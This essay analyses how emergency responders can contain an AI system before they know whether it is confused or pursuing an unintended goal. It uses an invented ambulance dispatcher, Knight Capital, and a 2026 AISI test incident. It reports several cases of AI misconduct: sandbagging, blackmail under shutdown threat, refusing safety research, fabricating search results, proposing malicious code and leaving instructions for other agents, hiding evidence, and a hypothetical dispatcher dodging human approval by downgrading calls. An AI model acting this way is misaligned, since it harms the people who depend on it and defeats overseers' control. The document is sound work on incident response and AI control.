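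At Three Mile Island, the automatic system responded correctly, and operators who misunderstood the situation overrode it. Responders could make the same mistake with an AI system. In the invented flood, the dispatcher might hold crews back because it has just received a report that a bridge collapsed, while responders rely on an older report that the bridge is open. The responders would then hold the mistaken belief, but an explanation based on the eight-minute figure would still seem to fit perfectly.

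### What the emergency itself hides

Even calm and unbiased responders would struggle, because a crisis makes results worse everywhere and so removes the comparisons they would normally use. Suppose that people dispatching ambulances by hand in a neighboring town with similar flooding leave 15 of their first 20 distant calls waiting. The invented dispatcher left 18 waiting, so its decisions would account for perhaps three more than the flood alone would have caused. Without that comparison, responders might blame either the dispatcher or the flood for all 18.

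It may also take hours to find out what the right decision was. At Three Mile Island, several instruments went off their scales, and staff didn't recognize the full damage to the core until long after supervisors had taken charge. If a dispatcher withholds ambulances, responders have no crew on the road to find out whether it is passable, so a needless refusal can look justified for as long as the dispatcher keeps refusing.

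People's instructions change as well, and a system may act on an order that the people watching it have forgotten or never saw. A language model may also treat text as an order when nobody meant it as one. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which DeepSeek R1 read documentation about what would happen if it scored too well, and often took it as an instruction to underperform. Similarly, an AI dispatcher might take a notice asking ambulance stations to conserve fuel as an instruction to avoid long trips. To responders who hadn't seen the notice, the dispatcher would seem to be protecting the eight-minute figure.

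Several systems are also likely to fail together. At Three Mile Island, closed valves kept emergency water from the steam generators for the first eight minutes, until an operator noticed and opened them. The fault did not significantly affect the outcome, but it added to the confusion while the crew looked for the main problem. In a flood, a failed phone network might delay calls while a hospital's overloaded admissions system keeps ambulances waiting outside. Responders could repair both, see some improvement, and stop looking before examining how the AI dispatcher chose between callers.

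### Alarming behavior with ordinary explanations

Responders might hope to avoid these difficulties by looking at how such cases have usually turned out. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which AI models did something that looked sinister and researchers later found a more ordinary explanation.

In several cases, the model seems to have misjudged its situation. Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results because it took the planted material for an attack. Models in the Claude 4.5 family sometimes refused to help with safety research, including work on reducing self-preservation in AI, which could suggest that they were protecting themselves. Anthropic found that, in similar refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 may have mistaken the requests for a jailbreak, an attempt to trick it past its safety rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated tests as puzzles needing unconventional solutions,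 or as simulations without consequences.

In other cases, the wording of the task mattered more than observers had realized. In the best-known example, Anthropic's original blackmail scenario, a model reads fictional company emails, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and threatens to reveal the affair. Researchers led by Hopman studied this kind of behavior under threat of deletion, using a prompt that told the model to consider what its situation implied for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". Removing that instruction cut Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. Separate work found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it blackmailed.

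Missing guidance can have a similar effect. Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one tool and disobeyed when that tool malfunctioned, which looked like deliberate deception. The behavior disappeared once the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed. Clearer instructions also ended the resistance to shutdown in one well-known set of tests. Both results are relevant to emergencies, when tools often break and orders often conflict.

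Calling some of these explanations "benign" is generous. Blackmail still occurred in 18% of runs, and the deleted sentence had not asked for it. The list also includes Claude Mythos Preview's overly aggressive actions, although Anthropic later classed similar recklessness in another model as misalignment. Some Gemini models recognized that a scenario was testing for a particular misbehavior and then deliberately misbehaved. That may be reassuring about their wider aims, but such a model could do serious harm if it mistook a real flood for a test.

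The ten cases also can't provide a base rate, meaning the share of alarming incidents that turn out to have ordinary causes. The essay collects them to persuade readers that alarming behavior often has a benign explanation, so a case that ended differently would not have fit. Even ten cases drawn at random would leave much doubt. If 26% of all alarming incidents had a worse cause, a random sample of ten would still include none of those incidents about 5% of the time, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05.

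How cases reach investigators also skews the sample. Investigators need behavior that someone noticed and that they can reproduce. They would probably never see a system that hid its actions well or always had a plausible excuse. They would probably also miss many failures in real emergencies, where nobody saved the records. But people rarely investigate failures that look like plain faults, and most of those probably are plain faults. Missing the first group of cases makes unintended goals look rarer than they are, while leaving out the apparent faults makes them look more common. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

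Even a representative sample of language models in staged tests would be weak evidence about the hypothetical dispatcher, which was trained only on its eight-minute figure. The list is more useful to responders as a set of possibilities to check. The system might have mistaken real information for an attack or the emergency for an exercise, or it might have had an odd instruction or a broken tool.

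### What experiments have not tested

No published experiment seems to have put responders in a real or simulated emergency and asked them to work out whether an AI system was malfunctioning or pursuing an unintended goal. The closest studies leave out either the diagnosis or the emergency. Carro and Lagnado told participants what the user and the AI had each contributed. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) named and defined five kinds of failure, with an example of each, then asked participants whether they had experienced them. *AgentRx* deals with diagnosis, but from logs of finished tasks. Psychological research gives good reasons to expect mistakes in both directions during a crisis, but no estimate of how often each would occur.

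Such an experiment looks feasible. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests building pairs of models that take the same bad action for different reasons, to see whether an investigation can tell them apart. It also reports a rough version in which a model had to repay a friend. One model had a hidden task of sending the money to an address one letter different from the friend's. Another simply repaid the friend, and the researchers then replaced the friend's address with the misspelled one throughout its record. Both records showed a payment to the misspelled address, but only the first model had tried to divert the money.

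Researchers could do the same with simulated dispatchers and teams of real emergency staff. Half the teams would work with a dispatcher that has an outdated map, and half with one that habitually protects the eight-minute figure. Both dispatchers would make identical decisions on the first 20 calls. Each team would record its diagnosis and confidence, receive a verified map, and answer again. The researchers could vary how much time the teams had and whether the dispatcher explained its decisions. They would need to accept "cannot tell yet" as an answer, because it would be the correct one after the first 20 calls.

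## What a wrong diagnosis costs and how to act before the cause is known

Responders who can't yet tell whether an AI system is confused or pursuing an unintended goal still have to decide who controls it for the next hour. If they treat a system with an unintended goal as confused, they will give it better data and more time and leave it in charge, which helps it pursue that goal. In the invented flood, a dispatcher that protects its eight-minute figure would keep leaving distant callers without an ambulance while responders waited for a new map to take effect. Afterwards they might close the case without finding the real cause, and the same dispatcher would leave distant callers without an ambulance in every other city that uses it when that city flooded.

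If responders mistake a confused system for one with a bad goal, they will probably switch it off. Callers across the city then lose a service that most of them could still rely on, and the fault remains. Staff who take over by hand may use the same outdated map and leave the same callers waiting. Engineers could then spend months retraining the dispatcher when a new road file would have fixed the problem.

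### How Knight Capital made its losses worse

A wrong repair can also do harm by itself, as Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, found on 1 August 2012. Its trading software had no learned goal, but staff had to repair a fast automated system without knowing what was wrong with it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated and described the incident in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

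Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. In 2003 the company stopped using one of the program's features, Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program without checking whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 staff installed new code that was meant to replace Power Peg and that reused its on-off switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed.

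When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the reused switch turned on Power Peg, which no longer detected when an order was complete and so kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

Staff looked for the cause while the program went on trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still held Power Peg, so new orders set it off there too. The SEC's order doesn't record what the staff believed, but the step makes most sense if they blamed the new code. That would have been a reasonable suspicion, since undoing the latest change is often the right repair. It would also have been close to the truth,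 because the installation had caused the trouble by missing one server.

Knight had better evidence available. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Senior employees saw an unusually large position building in one account, but that account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from.

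Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the losses from growing, whether the fault lay in the new code, the old code or something else. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the program when it behaved abnormally and had not told its technology staff when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings. The order gives no estimate of how much the mistaken removal added to the loss.

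Disconnection would also have been a fairly easy choice for Knight, if anyone had been ready to make it. The company handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, so customers could have turned to other brokers. Disconnecting an ambulance dispatch system would be harder, because people waiting for an ambulance usually have no second dispatcher to call.

### Choosing a response for the next hour

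Suppose responders in the invented flood have three options and estimate how many critical calls would go unanswered in the next hour under each. They can load a verified map and leave the dispatcher in charge. They can load the map but have a person decide every distant call, while the dispatcher only recommends. Or they can dispatch every ambulance in the city by hand. All the numbers are invented.

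| Response | Missed if the old map was the trouble | Missed if the dispatcher avoids long trips | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New map, dispatcher in charge | 2 | 20 | 11 |
| Person decides distant calls | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Fully manual dispatch | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Requiring human approval causes some missed calls even when the map was the only problem, because people take longer to decide. Manual dispatch causes more missed calls because the staff have to handle the whole city.

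Let p be the probability that the dispatcher avoids long trips. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the expected number of missed calls:

New map: 2(1 − p) + 20p = 2 + 18p

Human approval: 5(1 − p) + 7p = 5 + 2p

Manual dispatch: 12

Loading the map and leaving the dispatcher in charge is best only if 2 + 18p is less than 5 + 2p, so p must be below 3/16, or about 0.19. Responders should therefore be more than 81% sure that the map was the trouble before they choose this option. The threshold is high because trusting a dispatcher that avoids long trips loses 13 more calls than supervising it would, while supervising a dispatcher that only needed a map loses just 3 more than trusting it would.

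The probability p should also cover any other cause that a new map wouldn't fix, such as a misread order to keep out of floodwater. A responder may think the map is the most likely single explanation and still put p well above 0.19.

At even odds, human approval is the best choice, with 6 missed calls expected. If responders knew the cause, they would pick the new map in one case and miss 2 calls, or pick human approval in the other and miss 7. That averages 4.5, so knowing the cause would prevent an average of 1.5 missed calls over the hour. A real test would prevent fewer because it can give the wrong answer.

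Waiting for a test can easily cost more than that. Suppose that responders leave the dispatcher running on its old map until the test is finished. It then misses calls at a rate of 20 an hour whichever explanation is true, since both predict the same behavior until something changes. If a perfect test takes a fraction t of the hour, the expected number of missed calls is

20t + 4.5(1 − t) = 4.5 + 15.5t

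This is less than 6 only if t is below about 0.097, so the test has to finish in just under six minutes. Forty minutes of re-runs on a saved copy would bring the total to nearly 15.

Responders can put a person in charge of distant calls immediately and run the test at the same time, provided the test doesn't take staff away from the phones. The dispatcher's recommendations are evidence too, because they show what it would do with the new map. If responders start at even odds and the dispatcher recommends sending a crew on four of the next five distant calls, the earlier calculation brings p down to about 0.015, and they can hand the calls back to the dispatcher. If it recommends a crew on only three of the five, p is 0.2, and they should keep the person in charge a little longer.

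Manual dispatch is never the best option with these numbers, but changing one of them can make it so. Suppose the AI dispatcher gets around the approval rule by marking distant calls as less urgent, so that many never reach the person meant to decide them. Under human approval, responders might then miss 15 calls instead of 7 if the dispatcher avoids long trips, and the expected total becomes 5 + 10p. The new map is now best when p is below 0.375, human approval between 0.375 and 0.7, and manual dispatch above 0.7. So responders should take over completely once they are fairly confident that the dispatcher both avoids long trips and can evade their supervision.

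Real estimates would be much rougher than these, but at even odds human approval remains better than the other two options unless its true average is above 11, nearly twice the estimate. Its range is also the narrowest after that of manual dispatch, and a narrow range matters to anyone more worried about a disastrous hour than an average one.

### Measures that help under either explanation

Human approval works well in the example because it takes away only the decisions that the dispatcher is getting wrong. Limits on a system's authority are most useful when operators set them in advance. AISI, the UK institute, had left internet access open in the July 2026 tests that led to attacks on outsiders. Willison (2026), who blogs about AI and programming, was most surprised by the lack of any network restrictions. Willison found the attacks unsurprising, since AISI had also switched off filters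 meant to prevent cyberattacks. AISI has since begun building finer controls on network access into these tests. Such controls could have blocked the attacks whatever the models believed about their targets.

Human approval can fail when there aren't enough people to give it. If 25 distant calls come in each hour and each takes three minutes to decide, one person has 75 minutes of work per hour and falls steadily further behind. During San Francisco's power cut, confirmation requests from Waymo's cars created a similar backlog. A tired person may also start accepting every recommendation, which in effect returns the decisions to the dispatcher without anyone having chosen to do so.

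Responders can also favor reversible steps and try them on a small scale first. If Knight's staff had removed the new code from one server and watched what happened, they would have set off Power Peg on one more server instead of seven. But reversing a step may not reverse its effects. The trades would still have gone through even if staff had put the code back. In a flood, dispatchers can recall an ambulance from a long detour, but a caller nearby may already have waited an hour for it.

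Verified information is also useful whichever explanation is right. It helps the dispatcher if its map was wrong, and it helps the people who take over if the dispatcher can't be trusted. But it doesn't change a system's goals, and it goes out of date quickly while the water is rising.

Before changing anything, someone should copy the records that investigators will need, because a restart or an update can destroy them. In an October 2026 post, METR argued that developers should protect the tools for observing AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior. Copying an AI dispatcher's files might take a few minutes, and responders can start sending ambulances to the worst cases by hand during that time.

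*If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a diagnosis can matter even if a company will never withdraw a profitable model, because there are many options between doing nothing and stopping deployment. The company can accept a less useful model in return for closer monitoring, or give its safety team more staff and computing power after an incident. Only closer monitoring would help within the hour, but the added staff and computing power affect how well prepared the company is for the next incident.

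### How AISI stopped its tests

The UK AISI's response shows that an organization can quickly contain a system without understanding it. On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI, the team running the tests began reviewing the model's activity within minutes and found that the model had proposed malicious code to a public software project.

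Staff then declared a security incident, stopped all the related tests and cut off internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, before they knew the cause, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They went through all 122 runs over the following hours and days to find out what had happened.

Stopping was clearly the right decision. It mainly caused a delay, because the tests were research and nobody outside depended on the models. An ambulance service that stopped using its models would have had to find, within the same hour, another way to send crews.

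A fast response after the alert could not make up for slow detection. The unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July, and AISI says its general security monitoring caught it only after it had happened. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block such actions during a test.

Switching off the models didn't remove what they had left behind. One had posted public messages offering to work with other AI agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these. If staff had stopped only the run that triggered the alert, another run could have continued its work. AISI worked with GitHub, the platform that hosted the software project, to remove the material. An operator who takes an AI dispatcher offline should likewise check for changes that would outlast it, such as calls it has marked as low priority.

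### Plans for larger emergencies

Several organizations have drawn up plans for "loss of control", meaning situations in which people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system. Most of these plans are for much larger disasters than a problem with one city's ambulances, but responders would likewise have to act before the cause is clear.

In the RAND Europe report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers set escalation rules, practice them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They also warn that ordinary cybersecurity tools, such as firewalls and malware detection, may not be enough, and that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant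 resources before anyone notices.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played a cabinet facing a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Without agreed triggers for action, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's own assessment of its model. They didn't have to diagnose the model's goals, because in this scenario criminals were misusing it. Having to do that as well would probably have given them even more to debate.

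A threshold based on visible harm would avoid some of this debate. In the invented flood, the rule might be that a person takes over a district's calls as soon as the dispatcher has left five critical callers there waiting more than 20 minutes, without anyone having to explain the delays first. The rule would sometimes remove a dispatcher when impassable roads were causing the delays, but by the figures used above, unnecessary supervision loses about three calls an hour.

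*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a more detailed plan in which the response depends on the cause. It recommends circuit breakers for accidental loss of control, such as several AI systems setting each other off. These are automatic cut-offs that operators can reset quickly, like the ones that halt stock trading in a steep fall. It recommends a series of increasingly severe steps for adversarial loss of control, where an AI system is deliberately undermining human control. Authorities would keep each step in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. The most severe step would be to shut down power and other critical infrastructure, accepting enormous harm to prevent something worse.

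The reasoning behind the two responses is sound, because an adversary adapts to countermeasures, while a runaway interaction stops once someone breaks the connection. But Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside the plan, and responders need both to choose a response. The plan includes a type of accident in which many interacting systems produce behavior that looks adversarial. It also requires extremely confident verification before a shutdown of critical infrastructure, though Gruetzemacher concedes that nobody may be able to get it quickly.

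The invented dispatcher doesn't fit either category well. If it protects its eight-minute figure, it is pursuing an unintended goal, but it isn't necessarily trying to undermine anyone's control. A quick reset would still be a mistake, because the dispatcher would go on protecting the figure afterward.

At the lowest level of severity, Gruetzemacher suggests automatic kill switches, isolation and human checkpoints for accidents, and closer monitoring and targeted isolation for adversaries. Responders could do nearly all of this at once. The two responses differ mainly on when to stop. While the cause is unknown, it seems wiser to cut a system off as quickly as an automatic kill switch would and restore it as cautiously as if it were an adversary. This leaves people without the system for longer, which may be acceptable for a trading program but not for a hospital system.

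Gruetzemacher also wants circuit breakers to disconnect the AI system if the breakers themselves fail. That is a safe default only if people can manage without the system, so the plan depends heavily on preparing society for shutdowns. Decision-makers will be readier to order a shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable. The dispatcher example supports this. With the original figures, if regular practice cut the calls missed under manual dispatch from 12 to 4, manual dispatch would be better than human approval at every value of p, and better than the new map unless p was below about 0.11. A city that practices manual dispatch therefore has much less need to work out what its AI system is aiming at.

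Some governments are adding AI to their general disaster planning. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. This could help, because much of what people need in a disaster is the same whatever caused it.

A general plan has limits, however. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises in which participants played senior US national security officials during a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. The participants favored "mutually incompatible" responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent, so they wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. But they also said they would need a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems,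 whoever was responsible. The exercises were two-hour role-plays, and they concerned who had attacked rather than why a known system was misbehaving. Still, they suggest that responders can share a plan for the first steps even when they disagree about the later ones.

### When to investigate the root cause

On 28 July 2026, the day of AISI's alert, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate serious AI incidents. The proposal followed a break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the worst to outside investigators, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

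The investigators would first establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, and whether the models had deceived people or worked together. They would then look for what in training caused the behavior and whether the developer's planned remedy would address that cause. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar episodes. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without some of its training data to see whether the behavior disappeared.

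METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. Even basic facts can come late. OpenAI realized that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face attack at least a week after the models' first problematic behavior, and by then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. The models' activity at Hugging Face had lasted only about two and a half days, so an investigation into motives could not have helped anyone contain it.

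Root-cause investigations are therefore for deciding what to do after containment, such as whether to restore a system, retrain it or withdraw every copy. Responders still need a decision rule for the first hour, and METR doesn't present these investigations as one.

### Whether the cause matters if containment is the same

AISI's staff stopped Mythos 5 without knowing what the model believed, and they would have done the same if it had been simply confused. Their success might suggest that the cause hardly matters in an emergency. One expert quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* makes a related point about that summer's incidents. People had built agents to find software weaknesses and put them in flawed or permissive environments, so talk of AI "going rogue" risks hiding the human decisions that made the incidents possible. On this view, responders should concentrate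 on what a system can reach.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the best reply, using the example of a model that deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make a program run faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model was deliberately escaping oversight, it will find a way around the filter, and the company will need stronger and more expensive measures. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that agents from several developers had repeatedly chosen unauthorized routes when those routes looked useful. That is a reason to expect some systems to get around simple blocks.

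The reply is right about weak containment, but it ties evasion too closely to intention. A dispatcher that protects its eight-minute figure could get around an approval rule simply because marking a call as less urgent keeps the figure high, without any idea that people would object. And a system that wants to escape a block may lack the skill or access. In the first hour, then, responders need to know whether the system will get around this particular block, a narrower question than what its motives are. They can partly answer it by imposing the block and watching the calls it doesn't cover.

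Knowing the cause saves more calls when the dispatcher can evade human approval. If approval works whether the map is wrong or the dispatcher is avoiding long trips, and the two explanations are equally likely, knowing for certain which is true saves an average of 1.5 calls. If the dispatcher can evade approval, relying on approval misses 15 calls when the dispatcher is avoiding long trips. Responders who knew the cause would use the new map if the old one was at fault and miss 2 calls, or switch to manual dispatch if the dispatcher was avoiding long trips and miss 12. That averages 7 missed calls, compared with 10 for the best choice without knowing, so knowing the cause saves 3. Containment that works on any system makes finding the cause less urgent, but in the flood that means manual dispatch, which misses 12 calls even if the map was the only fault.

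The cause matters most when someone wants to switch the system back on. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat returns everyone to where they started. Nobody might notice that the dispatcher was still a threat, because once the water goes down and routes are short again, it could perform perfectly for months, whatever goal it is pursuing. Before letting it handle distant calls again, its operators would have to test it on simulated floods, with a correct map and trips longer than eight minutes.
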